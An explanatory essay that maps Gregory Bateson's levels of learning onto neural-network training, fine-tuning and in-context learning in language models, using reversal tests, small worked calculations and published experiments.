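# Which of Bateson's levels of learning fit pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning

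## Bateson's levels and the parts of a language model

Bateson's levels of learning sort changes in behaviour by what changes. Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who later worked in psychiatry, animal communication and cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves. The lowest level in his scheme is a fixed response. Above it come a change of response, then a change in the way responses change, and, rarely, a change in that process too. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) drew his examples from dogs, rats, porpoises and psychiatric patients, but he did not exclude machines. He thought one should ask which level of learning a given machine reaches, rather than whether machines can learn.

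Engineers use the word "learning" for several processes in a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it a word at a time. One of them can take months and changes numbers stored in the program. Another takes seconds and changes no stored numbers, and its effects end with the conversation. Bateson's levels seem well suited to telling such processes apart, but he died long before anyone built a modern language model, and few authors since have explicitly matched his levels to these processes. Most claims that a process belongs on a particular level are therefore inferences from his definitions, so the definitions need some care.

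### The four levels

According to Visser's *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* (2003), the idea started when the psychologist Lawrence Frank told Bateson about a common observation in animal laboratories, that animals that have been through many experiments become "test-wise" and learn new tasks faster than newcomers. In a 1942 conference paper, Bateson named two kinds of learning: proto-learning, which is ordinary adaptation to reward and punishment, and deutero-learning, which is the change in proto-learning that comes from insight into the kind of situation the animal is in. Visser describes two graphs that distinguish them. One plots the percentage of correct responses against trials within a single experiment. The other plots the percentage correct after a fixed number of trials against the number of experiments the animal has been through. An animal can improve within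 every experiment without learning any faster from one experiment to the next.

Bateson extended this pair into a longer series in "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", an essay he wrote in 1964 and expanded in 1971 with a part on Learning III. He based the series on Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, in which a class is one level above its members and cannot be one of them. Learning about a class of tasks is likewise one level above learning a single task, so he treated the two as different in kind.

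Bateson introduces his levels by comparing learning to motion, since learning is a kind of change and physicists have long distinguished kinds of change. Velocity is the rate at which a body's position changes, acceleration is the rate at which its velocity changes, and acceleration can itself change. Zero learning is the current response, which corresponds to position. Learning I is a change in that response, as motion is a change in position. Learning II is a change in how Learning I proceeds, as acceleration is a change in motion.

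The comparison alone is too broad. A tired rat learns a maze more slowly than it did in the morning, so its Learning I has changed even though the rat has found nothing out. Bateson also orders the levels by the kind of error each corrects, which better excludes cases like the tired rat. He defines an error as a wrong choice that carries information the learner could use to do better next time. The ideal player of game theory can lose without making such an error, since it has already used everything it knows correctly. The events around an animal may indicate both which set of alternatives it should choose from and which member of that set it should choose. The animal can then pick the wrong member of the right set, or pick from the wrong set. Learning I revises the choice within an unchanged set, while Learning II revises the set itself.

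| Level | What changes | What the learner corrects | Counterpart in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero learning | Nothing; the response, right or wrong, is not open to correction by trial and error | Nothing | Position |
| Learning I | The response | A wrong choice within a fixed set of alternatives | Velocity |
| Learning II | The process of Learning I, for instance the set of alternatives, or the way the learner cuts experience into episodes | A choice from the wrong set | Acceleration |
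| Learning III | The process of Learning II, for instance the whole system of such sets | A fault in the system that supplies the sets | Rate of change of acceleration |

Zero learning covers any response that is not open to correction, however complicated it is and wherever it came from. Reflexes belong there, and so do simple circuits with their connections "soldered in". A performance that took months to acquire also counts once the animal gets it right nearly every time and has stopped changing. A worker who hears the factory whistle and concludes that it is noon shows zero learning too, although in ordinary speech he "learns" the time from it.

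Learning I covers most of what psychologists study as learning, including Pavlovian conditioning, learning through reward or avoidance, rote memorisation, getting used to a noise, and losing a habit after the rewards stop.

Learning II is harder to specify, because its definition relies on examples. It seems to include changes that help later learning and changes that hinder it. An animal that brings the right expectations to a new task learns it in fewer trials. One that brings the wrong expectations learns it more slowly or not at all, but has still undergone Learning II. Bateson also noticed that two sets of alternatives can share a member, so a learner can do the right thing for the wrong reason. This mistake reinforces itself, because the response keeps being rewarded.

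Bateson thought Learning III was difficult and rare even in people, and probably beyond other mammals. He believed character was largely a product of Learning II, and he looked for Learning III in psychotherapy, religious conversion and other upheavals of character. He listed several changes that would qualify, such as learning to form habits more readily or to limit the habits one forms. He also warned that some people who attempt Learning III become psychotic.

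Tosey (2006), in *Bateson's Levels Of Learning*, argues against picturing the levels as a staircase with the best learners at the top, because the levels run at the same time and a higher level can do harm as easily as good. A person who is learning a task, for example, is also learning what sort of situation the task is. Tosey adds that when teachers speak of "learning to learn" they often mean study skills, which are Learning I on Bateson's definitions. The same caution applies to machine learning, where the phrase is also common.

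### A dog in a harness

All of this depends on Bateson's notion of context, the collection of events that indicate to a learner which set of alternatives it is choosing from. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for something different, the text a language model has as input, which is better called the prompt.

In a Pavlovian laboratory, a buzzer sounds, food arrives a few seconds later, and after enough repetitions the dog begins to salivate at the buzzer. The context is the whole arrangement in which food follows the buzzer whatever the dog does. The dog can distinguish this arrangement from home, where a buzzer means somebody is at the door, partly by the sequence of events, but after long training the harness is enough. The harness signals that a series of contexts of a certain sort is about to begin, not that a particular buzzer is about to sound. Bateson calls a signal with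 this main function a context marker.

Punctuation is the way a learner divides the stream of events into episodes. In a laboratory, the sequence might be buzzer, twitch, food, pause, repeated all afternoon. One dog may divide this into episodes of "buzzer, wait, food", while another may divide it into "buzzer, twitch, food" and conclude that its twitch caused the food. Psychologists call a situation instrumental when the reward really does depend on the behaviour, so the twitching dog has mistaken a Pavlovian situation for an instrumental one. Nothing that happens will correct it, because the food keeps coming as long as it keeps twitching. Bateson held that ways of punctuating are generally neither true nor false and tend to confirm themselves, which is why he thought Learning II was so hard to undo. The opposite mistake does more damage, because a dog with long Pavlovian experience may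 sit and wait in a later task where trying things out would have brought food, and so never find this out.

Markers can also mislead. In experiments on what psychologists called experimental neurosis, an animal learns to tell an ellipse from a circle, and the experimenter then makes the two shapes more alike until no animal could tell them apart. The animal becomes severely disturbed. The disturbance does not appear in a naive animal given signals with random meaning, or when the familiar laboratory setting is missing. Bateson attributes this to the harness and the smell of the room, which still mark the situation as one for telling things apart after it has become one for guessing. The animal is wrong about the kind of context it is in, and no choice between the two shapes can correct that.

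Whether any learning has occurred also depends on punctuation. To say that the dog changed its response, one has to count the buzzer on the tenth day as the same buzzer, in the same context, as on the first. Bateson saw that nothing strictly forces this. Someone could insist that a buzzer after nine days of meals is a new event, and that the dog was built from the start to ignore a fresh buzzer and salivate at one with that history. The dog would then not have changed, and all learning would be zero learning. Bateson therefore assumes that the organisms he studies really do divide their experience into episodes they can treat as repeats, and he says openly that his whole thesis falls without this assumption. It is hard to doubt for dogs but much less obvious for a computer program.

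### The reversal test

Bateson needed a sign of Learning II that an experimenter could count, and he found one in the work of Bitterman and other psychologists on reversal learning. The experimenter teaches an animal to give one response to signal X and another to signal Y, until it reaches a fixed standard of accuracy. The experimenter then swaps the correct responses, retrains the animal to the same standard, swaps them again, and so on, counting the trials that each relearning takes. If the animal needs, say, sixty trials at the first reversal and still sixty at the tenth, it has only been repeating Learning I. If the number drops from sixty to forty and then to ten, the animal has learned something about reversal, which is Learning II.

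The flat result matters as much as the falling one. Bateson notes that an animal can learn a premise, and later learn its opposite, without getting better at reversals. One item of Learning I has simply replaced another. He applies the same argument one level up. A therapist may help a patient replace one deep assumption about other people with a different one, which Bateson considers a substantial achievement. But unless such replacements become easier, the change is still within Learning II and not yet Learning III. So the level of a change can't be judged from its size or its importance to the person who undergoes it.

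The test works because memory of the last answer cannot account for the gain; after a reversal, the last answer is wrong. Bateson reasons in the same way about experiments in which Hull, another psychologist, had people memorise lists of syllables. They got better from session to session although every list was new. Remembering an old list would, if anything, get in the way, so the improvement has to come from adapting to the kind of task. With only two mappings, a learner with a good memory could still improve by storing both and using its first mistake after a swap as the cue to switch. Bateson would presumably have accepted this as Learning II, because the mistake has become a context marker.

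At a marine park in Hawaii, trainers rewarded a porpoise only for behaviour they had not rewarded in earlier sessions. For fourteen sessions by Bateson's count, or fifteen by Visser's, the animal mostly repeated behaviour that had earned it fish before. Then it came on stage and produced eight conspicuous behaviours, four of them new to observers of the species. The porpoise seems to have worked out a rule about the whole series of sessions. The experiment was not entirely clean, though, because the trainers several times gave the animal fish it had not earned, to keep it from giving up.

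### Weights, activations and prompts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of stored numbers, its weights. Each weight sets how strongly one small unit of the network influences another. Given an input, such as a sentence in numerical form, the network uses these weights in many layers of arithmetic to compute an output. The temporary numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which differ from one input to the next. The weights stay the same unless someone trains the network.

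Training runs in small steps. The network produces an output, and a training program measures how far it is from the desired one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The training procedure is everything that determines these shifts: the update rule, its settings (such as the size of each shift), the objective that defines an error, and the choice of data.

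A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its prompt is all the text available to it when it produces the next word, including the user's question, any instructions or documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Developers begin with pretraining, by far the largest stage, which adjusts the model's weights so that it learns to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning then updates the weights further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Some fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate, and some scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stop changing, and it is called frozen.

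A frozen model can still get better at a task as its prompt supplies examples, which is called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the most striking features of language models, because a model can pick up a new pattern from the prompt, even one that did not occur in its training, with no update to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains six film reviews, with the favourable ones labelled "blue" and the unfavourable ones "green", followed by a seventh without a label. A capable model will usually give the seventh review the right label. Without the six labelled reviews, it would have no way to tell that "blue" means favourable.

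The same six reviews could be used for fine-tuning instead. *IA2* (2025) describes this choice. A set of inputs and outputs can either change the weights, so that the model answers a bare query correctly, or be placed in the prompt before the query, leaving the weights unchanged. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026), a preprint, describes new data as stored either in a state that the frozen model recomputes on every pass or in the weights. It compares the two routes by how many bits the new data save the model in encoding answers to held-out questions. This measures how much the responses have improved, but not whether the model has also become a faster learner, which Bateson would have asked next.

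Freezing the weights is a convention, and some researchers drop it. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests models in which some of the weights keep updating while the model reads. It compares three runs on the same questions. In the first, a frozen model reads a whole document of up to 64,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process). In the second, the frozen model reads only the last stretch of the document. In the third, the model reads the whole document in pieces, updating its "fast" weights as it goes, and then answers from the last stretch alone. Any advantage of the third run over the second measures what the weights retained from the rest of the document.

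### Three questions for every case

The learner is harder to identify with a language model than with a dog. It could be the network whose weights are changing, the frozen model together with its prompt, or a larger system that includes the developers who read the test results and adjust the training. Bateson himself drew this boundary differently in different cases. He thought that no adult organism on earth achieves Learning IV, but that evolution and individual development achieve it in combination, which makes the learner a lineage rather than an animal. In another essay in the same book, he describes a computer as one arc of a larger circuit that always includes a person and an environment, and he attributes mental character to the circuit, not the computer. A process may well be at one level for the network and at another for the network plus its developers.

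A change of response can be identified only when the same situation recurs, so to apply Bateson's levels we have to decide what counts as the same situation. In training, the repeat might be an identical sentence, another sentence of the same kind, or a whole task. Within a prompt, it might be the next labelled review. Bateson could assume that the dog punctuates its own experience, dividing it into episodes. With a network, an engineer usually decides where one episode stops and the next starts, and these divisions may not correspond to anything in the model's computation.

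The reversal test can show whether a change alters only the learner's response or also how it acquires later responses. The experimenter swaps "blue" and "green", counts how many labelled reviews the model needs before it gets the colours right again, then swaps them back and repeats the count. If the count falls from one swap to the next, that is evidence of Learning II. If it stays flat, each habit has merely replaced the one before. The experimenter can run the same test on weight updates and on examples in a prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

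## A network trained on one task by weight updates

The plainest case is a network with one task, a fixed stock of examples and an update rule that stays the same throughout. Nearly all such rules are versions of gradient descent, which puts a formula to the small shifts of training. The loss L is a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. The gradient, dL/dw, is how steeply L would rise if a weight w were slightly larger, and the program moves the weight the other way:

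new w = w − r × dL/dw

The number r is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Gradient descent resembles Learning I in the ways that matter most to Bateson's definition. After training, the network responds differently to the same input, an error caused the change, and the set of alternatives is the same as before. The network's architecture and the choice of loss determine which responses training could ever reach, and the updates only move the network among them. In Bateson's comparison with motion, the current weights are the position and the updates are the velocity. The match is imperfect because a rat has to try the left arm of a maze to find out that it is empty, whereas the gradient gives the better direction before the network has tried it. But Bateson defined an error by the information it carries for next time, and a gradient easily meets that definition.

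### Who has put networks on this level

At least two publications explicitly classify a network trained on one task as Learning I. Von Goldammer and Paul (2007), in *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication*, which takes its title from Bateson's essay, explain why in programming terms. In zero learning, neither a program's instructions nor its data change as it runs. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which would answer the same moves with the same game every time. In Learning I, the data change but the instructions do not. A neural network fits this description because its weights are the data and its update rule is the instructions. Learning II would need a machine that changes its algorithm on its own, and they believe that no machine built on classical logic can do this.

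Von Goldammer and Paul also hold that such systems have no environment. They argue that a robot on a car assembly line has one only for an observer, because the screws and car bodies that matter to its work are already part of its program. They conclude that networks do not really learn at all, which seems inconsistent with having just assigned them a level of learning. The argument is also weaker for a network than for the robot. A network's update rule works the same way on examples collected after the programmer wrote it, so the data do come from outside the program in an ordinary sense. Counting errors could not settle whether the network has a "standpoint" of its own, which is what von Goldammer and Paul mostly care about.

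A count could settle their remaining claim, which concerns the reversal test. They write that nobody would expect a neural network's relearning to get shorter over a series of reversals, and that "nobody ever has observed" it.

Griffiths (2021) is more generous in *Artificial Intelligence Seen Through the Lens of Bateson's Ecology of Mind*. He finds Learning I clearly present in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and thinks the field is pushing towards Learning II but has not reached it. He is impressed that the results of processing change later processing, but he stops short of calling this Learning II because the changes stay within a fixed architecture and the programs that make them never change themselves. He also sees nothing in deep learning like a child's development, or like a person learning mathematics or a musical instrument from complete ignorance.

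That last requirement seems to go beyond Bateson's. A rat that gets quicker at reversals has acquired no new family of abilities, but Bateson says it has achieved Learning II. Griffiths describes the reversal test as the sign of this level but doesn't report how any network performed on it. Griffiths's complaint about programs that never change implies a standard closer to Bateson's definition, though one that is very easy to meet.

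### One weight and a flipping target

A network small enough to work out by hand has one weight w, and its output is simply w. The target t is +1. The error is e = t − w and the loss is ½e², so the slope dL/dw is −e and each step adds r × e to the weight. The error that remains is

e_next = (1 − r) × e

With r = 0.2, each step removes a fifth of the error. Suppose an experimenter flips the target between +1 and −1 each time the error falls to 0.1 or less. Just after a flip, the weight is still near the old target, so the error is close to 2. It takes fourteen steps to fall below 0.1, and it still takes fourteen after the hundredth flip. The network comes within 0.1 of each new target but learns nothing about the flipping, so this is Learning I alone.

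Suppose we add an outer rule that raises r by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.5, each time a large error returns after the weight has settled and the weight then recovers.

| Reversal | Steps with r fixed at 0.2 | r under the outer rule | Steps under the outer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 2nd | 14 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 3rd | 14 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 4th | 14 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5th and later | 14 | 0.5 | 5 |

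This is Learning II in Bateson's scheme. The change is in a setting of the training procedure and cannot be seen in the weight, which ends up near 1 whether it took fourteen steps to get there or five. The level therefore depends on whether we count the outer rule as part of the learner.

The falling column is not enough to show learning, because a timer that raised r at intervals, whatever the target did, could produce similar numbers. As with the tired rat, that change would not be learning. The change can safely be called learning only if the errors cause it.

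*Flexible learning in complex worlds* (Leimar, Quiñones and Bshary, 2023) simulates a similar example with foraging animals in mind. Its baseline is the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning. Like the one-weight rule, the model changes the estimated value of a stimulus by a learning rate times the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. The simulated animal chose between a rewarded and an unrewarded stimulus, and the rewards swapped after every 100 trials, three times in all. With a constant learning rate, the animal got no better from one reversal to the next. When a second algorithm, Autostep, adjusted the rates, performance improved with each reversal, starting from the first. Autostep raises a rate when successive corrections point the same way and lowers it when they overshoot.

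The gain did not carry over to new problems. When every block of 100 trials used a new pair of stimuli, neither version improved, because Autostep keeps a separate rate for each feature and a new feature starts at the original rate. The gain is therefore a narrow sort of Learning II, tied to the stimuli that produced it. A low rate also does better than a high one where rewards vary at random, because it averages over more trials. At r = 1, the single weight would equal the last target it received, including any noise.

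### Networks with more than one weight

Von Goldammer and Paul remark that the steps of training form a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. The count stays flat for the single weight because, with r fixed, the present state is w, and w can store only the current answer. In a larger network, many different settings of the weights give the same answers, and these settings can differ in how fast later training changes them. So the weights could in principle hold some Learning II even though the update rule never changes.

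Extra weights can also make reversal harder. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that in theory reversal learning fails in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several layers of weights. Two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose the output is a × b, both weights start at 1, and the target flips from +1 to −1. Gradient descent shrinks both weights equally towards 0. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the updates also shrink, and training stalls at a saddle point with the output halfway to the new answer. If a and b differ slightly, the network gets past this point, but slowly. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − r²e², where r is the learning rate and e is the error, so with small steps the difference shrinks and later reversals tend to take longer than earlier ones.

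Experiments on larger networks under ordinary training show something similar. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) alternated two tasks that required unrelated responses to the same inputs, without telling the network which task was current. Under plain gradient descent, the network overwrote one task with the other at every switch, and it adapted more slowly as training continued. They suggest that each switch leaves the weights at a poor starting point for learning. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), a simulated electrical network learned task A, then a conflicting task B, then A again. The second round on A recovered most of the performance but did not reach the first round's lowest loss in the same number of steps.

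Researchers call the more general decline loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes it as a reduced ability to learn or generalise from new data, which appears when the tasks in a series change abruptly. Some of its experiments reassign the labels with each new task, which is close to a reversal series with many mappings. The decline looks more like fatigue than Learning II, because no error has been corrected at the higher level. One could still call it Learning II, since the process of Learning I has changed and Bateson allows changes that hinder.

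### Savings, and a network that speeds up

At first sight, other results contradict the 2007 claim. Psychologists call it "savings" when relearning something forgotten takes less effort than learning it for the first time, and networks show savings too. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained a speech model on one language and then switched it to another, like a child adopted abroad. When the model was later trained again on its first language, German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously learned only the second language. Removing the earliest layers eliminated the advantage, so it could be traced to particular weights. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) finds that a model also relearns single associations faster than it learns others with matched exposure that it had never learned.

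Savings alone are a remnant of Learning I, since what survives is part of an old answer. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, come closer to reversal learning. They trained a small network to tell one target odour from 200 others, flipped all the labels, and retrained only the output layer. This network learned the flipped task faster than one with random weights because its hidden layer had come to represent the features that separate the odours, and features that line up with a set of labels line up equally well with the same labels reversed. The first training therefore changed how the network learns. But the experiment included only one reversal and compared the network with an untrained one. An animal that needs sixty trials at every reversal might also learn faster than an untrained animal, so the result leaves open whether a tenth reversal would go faster than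 the first.

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image network on a series of ten yes/no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object, adding them one at a time. At each stage the network trained on a mixture of the new question and all the old ones until it reached 95% accuracy on every one. The second question was harder to learn than the first, but from the third on, each new question took fewer examples. Bringing an old question back to 95% also took steadily less training the more times the network had practised it. The network had no special mechanism built in for this. The experiment is not a reversal test, though, because the old answers stayed correct and the network received a code with every picture identifying the question. In Bateson's terms, the experimenters supplied the context marker, so the network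 never had to discover that the context had changed.

The strongest evidence against von Goldammer and Paul comes from a second network in the experiment by Sandbrink and colleagues. It has two sets of weights, each multiplied by a single adjustable number called a gate, and its output is the sum of the two. Gradient descent trains both the gates and the weights. The researchers made the gates learn much faster than the weights and added penalties that keep the gates positive and their total bounded. In the early blocks, this network also overwrites what it learned on the previous task. Later, each set of weights specialises in one task, and the network adapts to a switch mainly by turning one gate down and the other up. Adaptation then gets faster from switch to switch, as it does in people who practise two alternating tasks.

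The acceleration reinforces itself, because a gate moves faster when the weights behind it better match one of the tasks, and a closed gate protects its weights from being overwritten. Relearning gets shorter even though the learning rates stay constant and the only changes are to what von Goldammer and Paul would call the data. Their step from "the instructions do not change" to "Learning I" therefore does not hold in general. The network stores both mappings and uses the error after a switch as its cue, a strategy Bateson would presumably have accepted from an animal with a good memory.

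The demonstration is small. It mostly concerns linear networks, with a proof of concept on handwritten digits, and the speed-up depended on the penalties and uneven learning rates. Without them, the number of trials to criterion rose. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found a related effect in language models without any such design. They fine-tuned the models on a set of documents in a fixed, repeating order, and the models began to recover from forgetting a document before it reappeared. The effect was more robust in models with more weights, as one would expect if learning about the series needs spare capacity. This recovery is not measured in trials to criterion, so it cannot replace the reversal test. Networks trained in advance on many reversal problems are a separate case. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*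 compares some of them with rats, which needed fewer trials for the later switches.

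## A frozen model that adapts to examples in its prompt

In the experiments so far, learning changed a network's weights. A frozen model cannot learn in that way, but its answers still depend on what its prompt contains. Here is a complete prompt:

```
kettle: vo
sparrow: mip
hammer: vo
trout: mip
ladder:
```

A capable language model will very probably continue with "vo", because the kettle and the hammer have that label and the two animals have the other label. If the prompt were only "ladder:", nothing in it would point to "vo", and the model might write a definition instead.

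From Bateson's definitions, one could infer that this is zero learning or that it is Learning I. The disagreement is mostly about whether "ladder:" after four examples is the same question as "ladder:" alone.

### The case for zero learning

A frozen model resembles the "soldered in" circuits that Bateson placed at zero learning, because reading a prompt doesn't change its weights. The same prompt therefore gives the same probabilities for the next word each time. Programs often pick the next word at random according to these probabilities, so the text can vary between runs, but Bateson also allowed random behaviour at zero learning.

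The comparison is slightly off because the routes that information takes through a language model change with the input. For every prompt, components called attention heads compute how much each word should draw on each earlier word. But the rules for choosing the routes are in the weights, which stay the same while the model processes a prompt.

Von Goldammer and Paul would presumably agree with this classification, since a frozen model given the same prompt twice is like Deep Blue facing the same moves twice.

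A model that works out a new task from four examples, or asks a question to find out which task the user means, could still be at Bateson's lowest level, zero learning. Bateson places the game-theory player at this level. The player is a mathematical fiction that carries out every computation a game calls for and always acts on the result. It can respond to an opponent's overall strategy as well as to single moves, and it can make exploratory moves when it computes that the information will be worth having. In the game of matching pennies it chooses heads or tails at random, since any pattern would help the opponent. Bateson counts all of this as zero learning because the player goes through the same computations and reaches the same decision when the same problem returns. He concludes that very complex adaptive behaviour can rest on nothing higher.

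Bateson's warning about repeatable context is a bigger problem for a language model than for a dog. Someone can always deny that the dog has learned by insisting that a buzzer after nine days of meals is a new event, but this objection is only philosophical, since nobody can return the dog to its first day. With a frozen model, the claim that the two events differ simply describes the input. The network receives the four examples and "ladder:" as one sequence, and "ladder:" alone as another. Anyone can run either again, in any order, and get the same probabilities. On this description, the model has only discriminated between two inputs.

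### The case for Learning I

Bateson also describes Learning I as the cases in which something responds differently at Time 2 than it did at Time 1. If only "ladder:" counts as the question, the model does this. Bateson adds that the events of Time 1 are not part of the context at Time 2, since including them would make every context unique. By this rule, the four examples in the prompt belong to the learner's history rather than to the question.

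Bateson also requires the correction of errors of choice, so a different response to the same stimulus is not enough. A lamp with a push-button turns on at the first press and off at the second, but it has not learned anything, because it made no error for the second press to correct.

The method in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) shows how a prompt can meet this requirement. A language model computes probabilities for the next word at every position in its prompt, including positions where the prompt already supplies that word. At "hammer:" it therefore assigns probabilities to "vo" and "mip" before it processes the answer. Kossen and colleagues used this to measure a whole learning curve in a single pass through a long prompt. On a standard task of judging film reviews, the models became more accurate and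 put more probability on the right label as the examples accumulated. Each example is in effect a trial followed by the correct answer, even if the model never prints its guess. The guess does not affect what comes next, but neither does the dog's salivation in Pavlovian conditioning, which Bateson counts as Learning I.

It is less clear whether the network uses the gap between its guess and the answer. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) lists several competing accounts, including that in-context learning is an implicit form of gradient descent and that it is error-driven learning. The second would explain why rarer items shift a model's behaviour more than common ones, an effect also seen in people. Either account would bring in-context learning closer to Bateson's definition.

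The improvement disappears when the conversation ends, but that doesn't rule it out as Learning I, because Bateson sets no minimum duration. He includes habituation, and an animal that has become used to a noise can lose that habituation after a gap. The examples also leave a physical trace while the conversation lasts, because programs usually keep the activations from earlier text in memory and reuse them for each new word. Dherin and colleagues argue that a prompt can act on part of the network much as a change of weights would.

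### A fixed rule whose answer changes

A small calculation shows how the two descriptions can fit the same process. Suppose that X means either 1 or 0, and that a program starts with a probability of 0.8 that it means 1. The program then receives examples that are right 90 per cent of the time. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each meaning by the probability of seeing that example if the meaning were correct, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After one example in which X means 0, the program gets

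P(X means 1) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Its best answer was 1 and is now 0. Further examples move the probability in the same way.

| Examples so far | Probability that X means 1 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

The starting probability, the 90 per cent and the rule itself never change. Someone could therefore work out the answer to every possible list of examples in advance and store the answers in a table, and a program that only looked them up would give the same answers. The table describes zero learning if we treat it as a list of inputs with fixed outputs, and Learning I if we treat it as the history of one learner who is repeatedly asked what X means. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so we can't decide between them by observing more of the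 program's answers.

This program also seems to match Bateson's player. Its first answer may have been wrong, but it was the best answer given the information it had, so it was not an error in Bateson's sense. Bateson puts his player at zero learning even when it discovers an opponent's strategy during play. Discovering what X means is much the same, even though it might seem to add to the program's future skill. So on his wording, a perfect in-context learner would stay at zero learning however much it found out from its prompt.

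It seems odd that a flawless learner should rank below a flawed one, though less odd if, as Tosey argues, the levels don't rank learners. In any case, real models are not flawless. An ideal player would do equally well whichever symbols the experimenter chose. Ghosh et al. (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested models on artificial formal languages and found that what they learned from a prompt depended on which tokens made up the language's vocabulary. It also varied a good deal between models of different sizes and families.

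A real model can therefore make errors in Bateson's sense, because it sometimes misuses information in its prompt. The examples can correct its answers about a particular topic, but correcting how it reads examples would belong to Learning II.

### How a model matches one example with another

Bateson assumed that animals themselves divide their experience into repeatable episodes. The corresponding hypothesis for a language model is that the network itself processes "hammer: vo" as the same kind of episode as "kettle: vo". Researchers can test this by examining the activations.

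The best-known mechanism of this kind is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, if a document mentions a woman with the unusual name Tamsin Okoro and the name Tamsin appears again much later, the head finds the first mention and copies "Okoro". The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* credits Elhage and colleagues with identifying the induction head in 2021.

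1. When the model first processes "Okoro", a head in an early layer adds to the activations at that position a record that the previous word was "Tamsin".
2. When the model reaches the second "Tamsin", a head in a later layer compares this word with the records at all earlier positions.
3. The record at "Okoro" matches, so the later head attends to that position and raises the probability that the next word is "Okoro".

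The whole sequence happens in the activations, so it works for a name that never occurred in training. It is also a simple form of punctuation, because the network treats two occurrences of a word as equivalent and uses what followed the first to predict what follows the second. In 2025, Crosbie and Shutova disabled the strongest induction heads in language models, and the models became significantly worse at learning from examples on language tasks and abstract patterns. Olsson and colleagues had earlier proposed that these heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, partly because they appear during training around when that ability improves sharply.

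However, literal copying cannot complete the prompt about the ladder. The word "ladder" has not appeared before, so there is nothing after it to copy. The colon has appeared four times, followed twice by "vo" and twice by "mip", so a head that matched only the colon would support both labels equally. To make "vo" more likely than "mip", the network has to represent the ladder as similar to the kettle and the hammer, and connect that similarity with the label.

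Other research suggests that models build a summary of what the examples have in common. According to *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues showed that a model compresses its examples into "task vectors" or "function vectors", which are lists of activations at particular layers. To test such a vector, a researcher runs the model on a prompt with examples, records the activations at those layers, and inserts them while the model processes a new question with no examples. If the model then performs the task, the inserted activations must have carried enough information to specify it. This is fairly good evidence that the network treats the separate examples as instances of one task.

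The same evidence can also support the opposite view, because the vector may only select a task that the model already learned in pretraining. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) concludes, from a proof about models whose pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks, that in-context learning in such models is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". The examples would then act as context markers, much as the harness does for a trained dog. Responding correctly to a familiar marker is zero learning, as when someone knows from the factory whistle that it is noon.

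If models used the examples only to identify the task, correct labels should matter little, as long as the examples made it clear what kind of task it was. Min and colleagues (2022) reported a result close to this: replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy. Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer prompts and measured both accuracy and the probability the models gave to the right answer. Where the models could do a task at all, random labels almost always made them worse. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, did worse on all nine tasks.

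They also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Two of the researchers collected private messages they had exchanged, and the model had to identify which of them had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and the Llama 2 models improved as the prompt supplied more examples. A model may well have learned in pretraining that people differ in style, but it could not have learned how these two people wrote, so selecting a stored task cannot explain the result. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models at several stages of training and found that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

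### Examples that fix the set of alternatives

Liu's own experiments show that examples influence more than the choice between labels. Each prompt contained eight labelled examples, such as a description of an animal followed by "dog" or "cat", and then a new description. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six models of up to 8 billion weights labelled at most 12 per cent of dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they got 51 to 86 per cent right. One model got 42 per cent right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none with eight "cat" labels.

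In another test, Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words: foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. The models put between 42 and 67 per cent of the probability on these five words together and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog". The examples seem to have worked as a context in Bateson's sense, and the models were choosing from the wrong set of alternatives. In one model, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but later layers replaced it with a label from the examples.

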